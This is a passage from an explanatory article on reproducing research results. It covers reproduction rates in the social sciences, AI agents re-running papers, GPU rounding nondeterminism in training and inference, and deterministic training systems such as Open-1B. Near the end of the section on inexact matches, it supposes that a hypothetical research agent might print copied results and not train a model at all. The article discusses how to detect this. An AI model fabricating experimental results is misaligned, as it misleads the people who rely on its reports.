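Xu and Yang also claim that checking packages before publication mattered more than requiring authors to deposit them, but the evidence for this is thin. The *American Journal of Political Science* has had outside checks since 2015, and its rate under the new rules is 84.4%. The *Journal of Politics* required deposits from 2015 but began checking only around 2021, and its rate is 81.2%. With 88 sampled papers each, that difference could easily be due to chance. The *American Political Science Review*, which also began checking around 2021, has a lower rate of 73.0%. In addition, the *American Journal of Political Science* made archiving mandatory in 2012, three years before Xu and Yang's cutoff for it. Its "before" rate of 47.0%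 therefore includes papers already under a deposit rule, which probably makes the effect of such rules look smaller than it was.

### Why other studies report lower rates

Miske, Abatayo and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioral sciences*, studied a much broader sample of 600 papers from 2009 to 2018, in 62 journals covering psychology, education, business, sociology, economics and political science. They searched for each paper's data and code, and emailed the author if they found nothing. They obtained data for 24% of the papers, and both data and code for 20%. In education, they obtained data for fewer than 3%.

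Analysts then tried to reproduce about 145 papers, usually one main claim per paper. They called a result precisely reproduced if every statistic they compared, such as the sample size, coefficient, test statistic or p-value, was identical. (A p-value measures how surprising a result would be if there were no real effect.) An approximate reproduction allowed differences of up to 15%, or 0.05 for p-values. WesternU's *Can Published Findings Be Reproduced?*, a release on the published version, gives overall rates of 54% for precise reproduction and 74% for at least approximate reproduction.

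Those averages combine very different tasks. With the authors' data and code, analysts precisely reproduced 77% of papers. With the data alone, they had to write the code from the paper's description, and the rate fell to about 43%. When the authors hadn't supplied data, analysts sometimes rebuilt the dataset from its original source, such as a census, and precisely reproduced only 11% of those papers. Authors who share code may also be more careful, so the code itself may not account for the whole difference.

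The reproduction rate depends on the choice of denominator even more here than in political science. Miske and colleagues report that 72% of the papers tested, but 17.5% of the full sample, reproduced at least approximately. These percentages come from the accepted manuscript, whose figures differ from the final ones by up to about three points. The researchers suggest that the lower figure measures how often outsiders can verify published results, while the higher one may be closer to how often papers report their results accurately. Reading the higher figure this way means assuming that papers with hidden data are about as accurate as the rest, which nobody has tested.

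Even when data and code were available, Miske and colleagues' rate of 77% was well below Xu and Yang's 94.4%. One likely reason is that Miske and colleagues compared more kinds of numbers. They also counted seven papers as failures because the materials were unusable, whereas Xu and Yang removed papers with inaccessible data before calculating their rate. The two studies also covered different journals. However, Xu and Yang's test should have been harder to pass, because it required every coefficient in a paper to match, while Miske and colleagues usually tested a single claim.

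Miske and colleagues also found that precise reproduction was more common where journals required authors to share data and code (71.9%) than where they had no such rule (40.3%). The rate was 65.0% at journals that also checked results before publication, no better than at those that only required sharing. But only about two of the 62 journals ran such checks in 2018, so this is weak evidence about whether checks work.

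Brodeur and colleagues report an 85% success rate for re-runs of 110 economics and political science papers from 2022 and 2023, all from journals that require authors to share data and code. Many of the re-runs took place at one-day "replication games", where small teams picked a paper from a shortlist. The sample was not random, and Brodeur and colleagues say the rate may be an optimistic upper bound. Their teams also fixed broken paths and installed missing software without counting either as a failure. Only about 30% of the shared packages included the raw data and the code for cleaning them, so most re-runs had to start from data that had already been cleaned.

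The rate is much lower when only perfect reproductions count. *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (2026) draws on 109 papers from the Institute for Replication, the network behind Brodeur and colleagues' project, and lists 59 of them (54%) as perfect computational reproductions. If the two samples largely overlap, roughly three in ten papers were judged reproducible but not perfectly so.

In biomedicine, the result depended heavily on which AI agent did the re-running. *ClaroAI-Bench* tests agents on 35 papers funded by the US National Institutes of Health, 33 of them computational. The agent has to find the data and code, rebuild the software environment, run the analysis and compare the outcome with the published claims. Claude Code with all its tools reproduced 20 of the 33, or 60.6%, though with so few papers the 95% confidence interval runs from 42% to 76%. An agent that could only type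 commands into a terminal reproduced none of the same 33. Its failures therefore reflect its own limits rather than flaws in the papers, and a more capable agent than Claude Code might reproduce some of the remaining 13.

Among recent studies that tested individual claims, the one in finance found the lowest reproduction rate. In *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (2026), AI agents reproduced the main estimate for 128 of 305 claims, or 42%. The median gap between their estimate and the published one was 46% of the published value. But some journal websites blocked the agents from downloading the authors' code, and the researchers counted it as missing. The 42% is therefore not a pure re-execution rate and is probably more comparable to Miske and colleagues' results for papers without code.

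| Study | Papers or packages tested | What counted as success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and Yang | 251 political science papers with usable packages | Every main-text regression coefficient equal after rounding | 94.4% |
| Brodeur and colleagues | 110 economics and political science papers from journals that require sharing | Published results obtained, after fixes to paths and software | 85% |
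| Miske and colleagues | About 145 social and behavioral science papers, some without code | Every compared statistic identical | 54% |
| *ClaroAI-Bench* | 33 computational biomedical papers | Agent's results agree with the published claims | 60.6% |
| *The State of Open Science in Software Engineering Research* | 100 software engineering packages | Results match the original study | 14% |

Some projects that call themselves reproducibility studies don't re-run anything in this sense. *A scoping review on metrics to quantify reproducibility* covers 49 large-scale projects, of which only 23 clearly defined "reproducibility" and 27 applied the same analysis to different data. The two kinds of result are easy to confuse because the numbers can be similar. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), a companion to Miske and colleagues' study, reports that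 151 of 274 claims (55.1%) held up in replications. That is close to the 54% for precise reproduction, but it measures whether a finding appears again in a new study.

### Why re-runs fail, and what that says about the original

Xu and Yang give a reason for every paper in their sample that was not fully reproducible. Sorting their notes into causes gives this breakdown of the 147 papers:

| Cause | Papers | Share | Evidence against the published number? |
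|---|---|---|---|
| No package posted | 109 | 74% | No |
| Restricted or proprietary data | 24 | 16% | No |
| A needed data file missing, restricted or unreadable in an otherwise usable package | 6 | 4% | No |
| The workflow could not complete or interpret part of the analysis | 5 | 3% | No |
| Code for a reported model missing | 1 | 1% | Weak at most |
| Old code crashed after producing some valid estimates | 1 | 1% | No |
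| Code ran and gave different numbers | 1 | 1% | Yes |

Only one of the 251 papers with usable materials was clearly contradicted by its own code. Even that paper's published number may be correct, since the author could have posted an old version of the script. The 29.6% for the early years is therefore much less alarming than it sounds, because it mostly reflects how well researchers kept and posted their files.

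Still, a missing file leaves the result unverified, and how suspicious that is depends on the circumstances. A political scientist who published in 2011 and wasn't required to deposit data may have lost it in a change of computers. The invented research agent finished its runs recently, on machines its owner pays for, so the owner has more reason to be suspicious if the agent can't produce the dataset behind its 84.2.

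Many problems don't appear in the table because the re-runner repairs them. A script may begin by opening a folder such as "C:\Users\john", which exists only on the author's computer. Four of the ten packages in Xu and Yang's list of larger repairs called add-on commands for the statistics program Stata that they didn't include. Others relied on outdated syntax. These problems don't indicate whether the original run took place or what it returned. In one of the ten, however, the script used a column name that the posted data didn't contain, so the script and data can't have produced the published table exactly as posted. The numbers matched once Xu and Yang's workflow had corrected the name, so the discrepancy was harmless, but a re-runner should record such a fix.

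Undocumented steps cause similar trouble. *PaperRepro* (2026), which describes an automated checker for social science papers, gives the example of one script that builds a combined dataset and a later one that draws a figure from it. If the order of the scripts isn't documented, someone re-running the analysis may start with the second and get an error. *From Guidelines to Practice* (2026) reports 47 usability tests in which people tried to reproduce computational social science methods under three conditions, and a standardized software environment reduced failures to run more than documentation alone did.

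Changing the software version can also change the results without causing an error. One of Brodeur and colleagues' teams re-ran a paper in a different version of the original software and got estimates that differed noticeably in both size and significance. Other teams rewrote analyses for different statistical software and found major differences in 3 of 23 attempts and minor ones in 10. In such cases, the original log may accurately record what the program printed, but the conclusion is still doubtful if it holds only in one version of one program.

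A different number of observations is harder to interpret. The agents' count differed from the paper's by more than 1% for 141 of the 163 finance claims that they failed to reproduce and for which both counts were available. The paper may have left out a rule for excluding data, the agents may have misapplied one, or the paper may be wrong. The re-runner should find the cause before disputing the estimate, because analyses of different samples can't be expected to agree. A mismatch doesn't prove anything on its own, since the counts also differed for some claims that the agents did reproduce.

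Randomness has almost no effect on Xu and Yang's 94.4% figure. They excluded simulations and standard errors, and their workflow doesn't handle studies that need very heavy computation. The remaining results are mostly arithmetic that should give the same coefficient every time, so they could require exact equality after rounding. A trained model's test score, by contrast, can vary by chance from one run to the next.

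## Why do two runs of the same training code on a GPU disagree?

Setting the random seed makes training code draw the same random numbers in each run, but it doesn't fix the order in which the GPU adds numbers, which can change between runs. GPUs round almost every calculation, so a different order can slightly change the result. Two runs with the same code, data and seed can therefore produce different models with different scores.

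### What a seed fixes

Training a neural network starts with random values for its weights, the numbers that make up the network. The program goes through the data in small batches, in random order, and adjusts the weights a little after each batch. One pass through all the data is an epoch. Many programs also randomly change the examples, such as by flipping an image, and some use dropout, which switches off a random part of the network at each step. All of these choices come from random generators, so anyone who knows the seeds can repeat them.

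It's easy to leave a random number generator unseeded, because a single script may use several. *Evaluation design conditions the expert-vs-auto MeSH gap* (2026), a study of models that screen medical papers, reports that its script set the seeds of two libraries but still gave different numbers when the same command was run twice. The researchers suspected oneDNN, a library that speeds up the calculations, but the differences remained after they switched it off. Their best remaining guess was that the seeds didn't fully control the initial weights. They stopped looking for the cause and reported the spread across runs.

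No seed controls the rounding differences between runs, so a log can't record a number that would reproduce them later. *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (Summers and Dinneen, 2021) makes this point about cuDNN, Nvidia's library of neural-network operations. Users can turn off cuDNN's nondeterminism, but this slows training.

### Why the order of addition matters

Computers store most numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent that places the point. The usual 32-bit format, FP32, keeps 24 binary digits. Around 100 million, that leaves a gap of 8 between one storable number and the next, so the computer rounds 100,000,001 back to 100,000,000. The order of the steps then changes the answer:

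(100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 = 0

(100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 1

In mathematical terms, floating-point addition is not associative: it matters which numbers the computer adds first.

Many models now run in 16-bit formats, which save memory and time but round more coarsely. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li et al., 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in BF16, a 16-bit format in which the next number after 1 is 1.0078125. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, which is more than half the gap, so the total rounds up to 1.0078125. If 1 and 0.0016 are added first, the result rounds down to 1, and adding 0.0027 then gives 1 again. In FP32, both orders give the same result.

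A single sum computed in high precision varies very little between runs. In *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications* (2024), Shanmugavelu, Taillefumier and colleagues added the same numbers ten times on a CPU, computing parts of the sum in parallel. They got five different totals, which all agreed to 15 digits. When they fixed the order of the additions, all ten totals were identical.

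### Where the order changes

A GPU runs programs called kernels, which divide their work among thousands of threads running at once. Most of the work in training is matrix multiplication. Each entry of the result is a long sum of products, so the threads each add up a portion of the sum and then combine these partial sums.

The simplest way to combine the threads' results is atomic addition. Each thread adds its portion to a shared total, and the hardware allows only one thread to do so at a time. Shanmugavelu and colleagues explain that the order depends on timing during the run. The same kernel on the same GPU can therefore return different totals for the same input.

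Other kernels combine the portions in a fixed order. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (Yang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes this order as a tree with three levels. Each thread adds the numbers it holds, the threads in a group (32 of them on Nvidia GPUs) combine their sums, and then the groups combine theirs. A kernel like this gives the same bits every time. But the shape of the tree depends on how many threads there are and how many numbers each one holds, so a second kernel for the same calculation may round differently.

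The person re-running an experiment often doesn't know which kernel ran. Nvidia's matrix library, cuBLAS, chooses one based on the size of the matrices, using rules that Nvidia doesn't publish. Other software includes an autotuner, which times many versions of a kernel when the program runs and keeps the fastest. If two versions are about equally fast, a small disturbance on the machine could change which one the autotuner keeps.

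Fused multiply-add changes the rounding of a calculation but not its order. A processor can calculate a × b + c in two steps, rounding after each, or in one fused instruction, rounding only at the end. Suppose it keeps three significant digits and calculates 1.23 × 1.23 − 1.51. The exact product is 1.5129. Rounding the product first gives 1.51 and an answer of 0, while rounding only at the end gives 0.0029. The compiler, which turns source code into machine instructions, often chooses between the two methods, so the same source code can give different bits after a compiler update.

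Changing the batch size changes the sizes of the matrices, so the GPU may run a different kernel. In training, the batch size is normally recorded, and changing it would change the experiment anyway. Batch size causes more trouble when a finished model is answering test questions, because the software groups questions for speed and may group them differently each time.

When training uses several GPUs, each one usually works on its own share of the data, and a communication library adds up the results. Re-running the code on four GPUs instead of eight halves the number of partial sums to add, which changes the rounding. Yuan and colleagues split language models across GPUs and found that token probabilities usually varied more with four L40S GPUs than with two, but they found no consistent pattern on A100 GPUs.

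Finally, a new generation of GPUs can have different matrix instructions and kernels. In *EigenAI*, Alves, Stephens and colleagues (2026) describe their company's service for checking a language model's output by re-running it and comparing the bytes. Every request must specify the GPU type and driver version, because otherwise the comparison could reject an honest result. Yang and colleagues note that the driver sometimes produces the final machine code when a program loads, so a driver update alone can change the bits, even in the same container.

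Other people's jobs can also affect the result if they share the GPU. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Determinism-Preserving GPU Spatial Sharing with VITAMIN-E*, tested two sharing systems that reshape a kernel to fit whatever part of the GPU is free. Over 1,000 trials with matched inputs, both systems gave results that differed from those on an unshared GPU. Systems that left the kernel unchanged, including Nvidia's own, gave bit-identical results. The researchers were promoting their own sharing system, but anyone re-running an experiment on a rented part of a GPU still has good reason to ask how the provider divides it.

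### How a last-bit difference grows

Most of these differences start in the last digit or two of a number. Summers and Dinneen tested how much a single-bit change matters. They trained a small image classifier, a 14-layer ResNet, on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. They made the training fully deterministic, then repeated it after changing one randomly chosen initial weight by the smallest amount that FP32 allows, for example from −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313.

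The two models' accuracies differed by 0.18 percentage points after one epoch, 2.33 points after two, and 10.42 points after three, when one model was at 41.27% and the other at 30.85%.

The difference grows because each training step starts from the weights the previous step produced. The changed weight slightly alters the network's outputs, which alters the adjustments to the other weights, so after one step the difference has spread through much of the network. If the difference doubled every ten steps, a rate chosen only for illustration, it would grow about a billionfold in 300 steps. Three epochs of this experiment took about 293 steps.

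After all 500 epochs of training, the models scored 90.0% and 90.12%. The gap in accuracy had nearly closed because both models had become good at the task, but they still differed. In a larger set of runs that differed by only one bit, pairs of models disagreed on average on 10.6% of the test images.

This growth depends on the model. When Summers and Dinneen repeated the experiment with linear models, which have no hidden layers between input and output, changing one bit didn't alter any test predictions. Adding one hidden layer was enough to make the results unstable.

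In another experiment, keeping the runs identical for the first 50 epochs before letting them differ hardly reduced the final spread. Someone who resumes from an early checkpoint therefore shouldn't expect much closer agreement than someone who starts from scratch.

### How far apart the scores end up

Summers and Dinneen trained 100 copies of the ResNet for each source of variation, holding the other sources fixed. They measured the standard deviation of the final accuracy, which is roughly how far a typical run is from the average.

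| What varied between runs | Standard deviation of accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Initial weights | 0.23 |
| Order of the training data | 0.25 |
| Random changes to the images | 0.23 |
| Rounding in cuDNN | 0.22 |
| One bit of one initial weight | 0.21 |
| Initial weights, data order, image changes and cuDNN together | 0.26 |

If the first four sources acted independently and their effects added up, the combined standard deviation would be √(0.23² + 0.25² + 0.23² + 0.22²) = 0.47, but it was only 0.26. Apparently any disturbance, however small, causes nearly the full variation, and further disturbances add little. Re-running an experiment with the original seed on a nondeterministic GPU therefore reduces the spread only from about 0.26 to 0.22.

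These results are from 2021 and come from small networks and older GPUs, and the variation differs a lot between experiments. For a larger ResNet on ImageNet, a much bigger image collection, Summers and Dinneen found a standard deviation of about 0.1 points. *Measuring Deep Learning Performance* (Coakley and Gundersen, 2026) cites work by Pham and colleagues in which hardware and software effects alone changed overall accuracy by up to 2.9% and accuracy on individual classes by up to 52.4%.

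Small training sets can make the spread much wider. *A solution to generalized learning from small training sets found in infants* (2025) reports 80 runs of a ResNet on a small set of object images, with an average accuracy of 58% and a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. An earlier batch of eight runs had the same standard deviation, so the spread wasn't caused by having too few runs. The researchers attribute it to known sources of nondeterminism, such as atomic additions, but they didn't separate the effect of rounding from that of random initial weights. In the medical screening study, the share of reading saved by one model changed by as much as 28 percentage points when the seed changed.

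A standard deviation can also be misleading about how bad an unlucky run gets. Coakley and Gundersen trained image classifiers and forecasting models 18,600 times, with 100 seeds for each experiment. The image classifiers' scores mostly came close to a bell curve, but the forecasting models' scores were often lopsided, with nearly three times as many unusually bad runs. A forecasting re-run that scores far below the logged result may be one of these bad runs. The study used deterministic training throughout, so all of this spread comes from seeds. Summers and Dinneen's results suggest that rounding would cause a similar spread, but they didn't test forecasting models.

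Variation on this scale can reverse a comparison between methods. Coakley and Gundersen describe an experiment in which Reimers and Gurevych compared two systems that find names in text. The systems' published scores were 90.94 and 91.21, but the lower-scoring system did better when both were run with many random seeds.

### Language models at temperature zero

A trained model can also give different answers from one run to the next. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, after calculating a probability for every possible token. The temperature setting controls how randomly the software picks each token. At temperature zero it always picks the most probable one (greedy decoding), so one would expect the same answer every time.

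Rounding differences can change which token a model picks when two tokens are almost equally likely. In one of Yuan and colleagues' examples, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. Under a different hardware setup, "have" got 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. The two answers then continued from different words, so the rest of their text could differ too.

Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, measured token probabilities while running each test prompt alongside different sets of other prompts on Nvidia and Huawei chips. Probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 shifted noticeably, while those close to 0 or 1 barely moved. The pattern was similar across the four models they tested. A model that is nearly certain of each token, or that writes short answers, should therefore diverge less often.

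Yuan and colleagues also measured the effect on benchmark scores. They ran four models with greedy decoding in 12 setups, covering every combination of GPU type (L40S or A100), number of GPUs (two or four) and batch size (8, 16 or 32 questions). AIME'24 has 30 competition mathematics problems, and MATH500 has 500 mathematics problems. The table gives the standard deviation of each model's accuracy over the 12 setups, in percentage points.

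| Model | AIME'24, BF16 | AIME'24, FP32 | MATH500, BF16 | MATH500, FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 | 0 | 1.04 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 | 0 | 1.59 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0.83 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.13 |

The 9.15 is a standard deviation, so the difference of "up to nine percentage points" that other papers often quote is an understatement. For 12 scores to have a standard deviation that large, the best and worst must be at least 17.5 points apart. Each AIME problem is worth 3.33 points, so the same model with the same settings must have solved at least six more problems in its best setup than in its worst.

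But it is also the most extreme figure in the table, and it comes from a test with only 30 problems. On the 500 problems of MATH500, the same model's standard deviation was about one point. The two DeepSeek models are reasoning models, which write out their working at length before they answer, so they have many more chances to diverge. Yuan and colleagues allowed them up to 32,768 tokens per answer, compared with 2,048 for the other two models.

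Averaging accuracy over many answers reduces the variation between setups. Yuan and colleagues also ran the models at a temperature of 0.7 to vary the answers, and averaged the accuracy over repeated attempts. For the model with the 9.15 figure, the standard deviation across six BF16 setups was 1.7 points with 16 attempts per problem and 0.4 points with 64.

A commercial provider may process a customer's question in the same batch as other customers' questions, so the batch size can change between runs. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) describes work by Thinking Machines Lab that traces varying outputs mainly to these changes. The evaluator can't control them or see them in a log.

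*The Price of an Explanation* (2026) reports differing scores across repeated runs of a search program that gets suggestions from a provider's language model. The program ran eight times with the same search seed and starting samples, and 23 of 120 tasks didn't get the same score in every run. If the provider's model was sampling at a temperature above zero, part of this variation would be deliberate randomness rather than rounding.

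They also found that repeats within one run can give false confidence. Some of the variation shifted a whole run up or down, with a standard deviation of 1.63 solved tasks. Repeats inside the run also varied, with a standard deviation of about 0.9. Averaging three repeats reduces only the variation between repeats, so the standard deviation of the average is √(1.63² + 0.9²/3) = 1.71 tasks, only slightly below the 1.86 for a single repeat.

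### What a checker can conclude from an inexact match

An inexact match is therefore not a sign that the log is false. Suppose the hypothetical research agent's model varies as much as Summers and Dinneen's ResNet did from rounding alone, with a standard deviation of 0.22 points. The difference between two correctly logged runs with the same seed would have a standard deviation of 0.22 × √2 = 0.31 points. The agent logged 84.0, 84.2 and 84.6, and the evaluator got 83.9, 84.3 and 84.4. These differences of 0.1 or 0.2 points are to be expected.

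The agent's owner can't blame every mismatch on nondeterminism, though. A standard deviation of 0.22 wouldn't come close to explaining a re-run result of 70. But the 0.22 comes from another model, and the standard deviation for the agent's code could be ten times larger or smaller. Running that code several times would show the actual spread, which is needed before deciding how large a difference to accept.

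An evaluator who reruns only the evaluation of a finished model can get the same wrong number every time. *Reproducible by Seed?* (Conde, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested six text-to-image models. Repeating a run exactly produced a bit-for-bit identical image. Generating the image in a batch instead of alone changed it for nearly all of the models, even with the same prompt and seed. In one comparison between two types of GPU, no images were identical. If the agent logged 84.2 using batches of 32 and the evaluator uses batches of 8, she could get 84.1 ten times in a row and wrongly conclude that 84.2 was impossible. Varying the batch size, and the GPU if possible, would help her see whether the score changes.

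Comparing only the early part of a training run saves money, but it can make two runs look more different than they end up. A single-bit difference left Summers and Dinneen's two models more than ten points apart after three epochs, but 0.12 points apart at the end.

Even an exact match can be suspicious. If the agent's script takes no steps to make training deterministic, and a re-run on a different type of GPU still reproduces every intermediate value to the last digit, the evaluator should check whether the script is training a model at all or printing copied results. A matching final score alone would be little reason for suspicion, because two genuine runs will often give the same score, such as 84.2, when rounded to one decimal place.

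## Can training be made to repeat bit for bit, and at what price?

Training can be made to repeat bit for bit on one machine, often just by changing a setting in the training software. Getting the same bits on another kind of GPU requires specially written software, whose developers report slowdowns from 12% to more than tenfold.

*Open-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes determinism from bitwise reproducibility, which people often confuse. A computation is deterministic if it returns the same bits every time on the same machine with the same software. It is bitwise reproducible if it also returns those bits on different hardware.

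Exact repetition would remove some of the guesswork from checking a logged result. The hypothetical agent logged 84.2 on one seed and the evaluator got 84.3, so she has to judge whether chance explains the difference. If both runs must produce the same bits, any difference means that the code, data, settings or machine changed. But the original run usually has to use the same special software, so the agent's owner has to accept a slower run too.

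### What a deterministic mode covers

PyTorch, a widely used framework for training neural networks, has an optional deterministic mode. Yang and colleagues describe it as switching to deterministic versions of operations and stopping with an error where none exists. PyTorch guarantees repeatable results only for one release on one platform. Intel's oneMKL, a mathematics library for CPUs, repeats its results only if the program, the processor instructions it uses and the number of threads all stay the same. Fixing the instructions can more than halve its speed.

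PyTorch's deterministic mode can also miss a source of nondeterminism. *Recency Is the Wrong Axis* (2026) reports running a language model twice in the same process on an Nvidia GH200. The outputs matched bit for bit at only 30% of positions, and deterministic mode didn't help. The paper traces the problem to the Nvidia cuDNN library's routine for attention, the step in which a language model relates each token to the others. With that routine switched off, every position matched and the model ran no slower. So it's worth running the code twice and comparing the bits before relying on deterministic mode.

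Even when PyTorch's deterministic mode makes repeated runs identical, changing the batch size or the number of GPUs can change the result. In *CertiSum*, Rhyner, Gao and colleagues (2026) had a model answer 32 questions in this mode at temperature zero. Repeating the questions one at a time on one GPU gave identical answers. Grouping the questions in fours changed 3 of the 32 answers, and also spreading the model over four GPUs changed 7.

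*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) gives a useful list of settings to record. Repeated runs of a trained model gave identical results when the researchers fixed the GPU model, the software versions, the number format and kernel variant, and the number of GPUs sharing each layer. The batch size could also affect the answer, but the text of the other questions in the batch never did.

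Estimates of the overhead of deterministic training vary. Rhyner and colleagues list 2% for Megatron Core, a library for training large language models, when it fixes the order of its sums. PyTorch's deterministic mode probably has a higher overhead. In their tests, Rhyner and colleagues' own system, CertiSum, ran up to 1.24 times as fast as ordinary 16-bit training and up to 1.70 times as fast as the deterministic version.

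### Removing the effect of batch size

In 2025, Thinking Machines Lab published batch-invariant kernels, which give each question the same answer whatever else is in the batch. According to *Detent* (2026), they use one configuration for matrix multiplication and a fixed split size for attention. SGLang and vLLM, two programs for running language models, now offer batch-invariant modes.

Hatta (2026), in *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft*, reports that the kernels gave 1,000 identical runs with an overhead of about 61.5% on the model Qwen3-8B, and that SGLang cut the overhead to about 34%. Yang and colleagues report a loss of about 20%, but only in the speed of matrix multiplication. Attention also has to run without some of its optimizations.

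These kernels aren't enough to make training repeatable, because they don't cover the backward pass, which computes the gradients used to adjust each weight. *DASH* (2026) found that gradients from ordinary attention kernels differ by around 0.0001 from one run to the next, while deterministic kernels return the same bits.

The Chinese company DeepSeek dealt with both problems in one system. According to its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company replaced Nvidia's cuBLAS library throughout because cuBLAS can't guarantee the same result for different batch sizes. DeepSeek also mostly gave up split-k, which divides one long sum among several of the GPU's processors when the batch is small.

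Attention was harder, because keeping each text on a single processor can leave other processors idle at the end of a job. DeepSeek wrote two kernels to solve this. The first handles a text on a single processor while the GPU is busy. The second uses several processors to finish the last few texts quickly, but adds the numbers in the same order as the first.

In the backward pass, the usual software relies on atomic additions. DeepSeek instead gives each processor its own total, then adds the totals in a fixed order. When several GPUs send results to the same GPU, it similarly works out in advance where each result will go.

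DeepSeek describes the overhead of repeatable training as minimal but gives no overall figure. That could well be accurate, since it says its matrix multiplication matches or beats the standard split-k version in most major cases. The stated purpose of repeatability is to help DeepSeek's own engineers find hardware faults and trace sudden jumps in the training loss. Donaghy and colleagues class DeepSeek among the developers that release a model's weights but leave some of the data or methods undisclosed, and outsiders can't repeat a training run without the missing information.

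### Reproducing the original rounding

In another approach, the original GPU can round in any way, and the checker copies its rounding. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) described an early version. As *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) summarizes it, the producer rounds intermediate results so that small hardware differences don't build up, and stores a record of the rounding decisions.

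A record of rounding decisions is necessary because rounding doesn't always remove a small difference. If one GPU computes 2.4999 and another computes 2.5001, rounding to whole numbers gives 2 and 3, which makes the difference much larger. If the producer recorded "down", the checker can round down too. Training produces an enormous number of intermediate results, and Badash and colleagues, who include two of the original researchers, say that storing the decisions is a heavy burden for the producer.

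Their newer system, Hawkeye, doesn't need this record. It recalculates an Nvidia GPU's matrix products on an ordinary CPU, bit for bit. The difficulty is that Nvidia doesn't fully document how its Tensor Cores, the circuits that multiply matrices, add and round. Badash and colleagues give an example with four products:

65,504 × 1 + 1 × 0.001 − 65,504 × 1 + 1 × 0.001

The exact answer is 0.002. An A100 GPU returns 0.0020, but an L40S returns 0.

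To work out what each chip does, the researchers fed it chosen numbers. To find the order of addition, they made one group of products very large, with signs chosen so that the group summed to zero, and made all the other products tiny. If the chip adds the large products to each other first, they cancel and the tiny ones remain in the total. Otherwise, rounding removes some of the tiny ones and the total changes. Repeating this for every possible group showed which products the chip adds together first. Other tests measured how many digits the chip keeps, which way it rounds, and how it treats numbers very close to zero.

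Badash and colleagues then wrote a simulator with the same behavior. It reproduced every matrix product they tried, including products of 4,096 × 4,096 matrices, on three generations of Nvidia GPU and in three number formats. The original run needs no changes and loses no speed, and the checker only has to know which GPU the run used.

Reproducing a GPU's matrix multiplications exactly on a CPU is very attractive for checking an existing result, but the checker also needs exact versions of the other operations in training. If the original program used atomic additions, the checker can't determine their order from the GPU model alone. A CPU is also slower than a GPU, so it is better suited to checking individual calculations than to repeating a long run.

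The way a software library divides each matrix product also affects the exact result. Yang and colleagues reconstructed how cuBLAS does this on three recent Nvidia GPUs. Their replacement kernels matched cuBLAS's output bit for bit, except in cases affected by a bug they found in the library.

### Open-1B

Open-1B is the most complete attempt so far to let outsiders check a language model's training. Gensyn, which develops verification technology, trained it in 2026 on 400 billion tokens. The model has 1.61 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Gensyn released the data, the training code, checkpoints saved every 100 steps, and a program for repeating any step on a CPU, an Nvidia GPU or an Apple computer.

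The arithmetic runs through RepOps, Gensyn's library of reproducible operations. RepOps adds numbers in one fixed order on every kind of hardware. It also avoids fused multiply-add, so it always rounds twice when computing a × b + c. Apple's GPUs treat subnormals (numbers extremely close to zero) as zero, while CPUs and Nvidia GPUs normally keep them. RepOps can't make an Apple GPU keep them, so it sets them to zero everywhere.

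A CPU, an Nvidia GPU and an Apple GPU generate three different sequences of random numbers from the same seed. An ordinary generator also produces each number from its current internal state, so the result can depend on how the machine divides the work. RepOps uses a counter-based generator, which calculates each number, such as the one at position 500, directly from the seed and the position. The number is the same regardless of which processor calculates it or when.

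The order of the data can't depend on the size of the cluster either. Gensyn's data loader uses the seed to put all the training text into one long sequence, cuts it into numbered windows, and assigns them to the GPUs in rotation. With 48 GPUs, the first GPU gets windows 0, 48, 96 and so on within a step, while with 8 it gets 0, 8, 16 and so on. Each step uses the same windows in both cases.

#### Repeating one step on one device

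A step in the main part of training used 48 GPUs, in six machines or nodes of eight. Each GPU processed six small batches, 288 in all, and the cluster combined their gradients to update the model. An auditor with one device does the same work in sequence:

1. She loads the model's state from before the step and rebuilds the 288 batches.
2. She processes the first GPU's six batches and adds up their gradients, then does the same for each of the other 47.
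3. She adds the gradients of the eight GPUs in each node, always in the same order, and takes the average.
4. She combines the six nodes' results in the same pairs as the cluster, ((1 + 2) + (3 + 4)) + (5 + 6), and averages again.
5. She updates the model and calculates a hash, a short fingerprint that should change if even one bit of the state is different. She compares this with the hash that Gensyn published for the step.

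Gensyn computes averages by multiplying by a precalculated reciprocal instead of dividing, because CPUs and Nvidia GPUs can divide by a whole number in slightly different ways.

At the speed Gensyn measured on one node, a single H100 would need about 15 minutes to repeat one of these steps and about 2.4 years to repeat all 80,957. Gensyn therefore wants many auditors to check different steps. It released a checkpoint only every 100 steps, so an auditor checking a step between two checkpoints may have to repeat the training from the earlier one.

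#### The price

Training took 29.5 days, including 27.8 days of actual computation. Gensyn compared its system with stock PyTorch, using the same model design and data:

| Nodes (eight H100s each) | PyTorch, 16-bit (tokens per second) | RepOps, 16-bit | RepOps, 8-bit | PyTorch's speed relative to 8-bit RepOps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 288,000 | 23,600 | 42,100 | 6.8× |
| 2 | 534,000 | 46,800 | 82,700 | 6.5× |
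| 4 | 923,000 | 91,800 | 159,700 | 5.8× |
| 6 | 1,136,000 | 129,100 | 217,500 | 5.2× |

The gap narrows on six nodes mainly because PyTorch loses more of its speed to communication between nodes. Gensyn's cluster had a slow network, so the gap might stay wider on a faster one.

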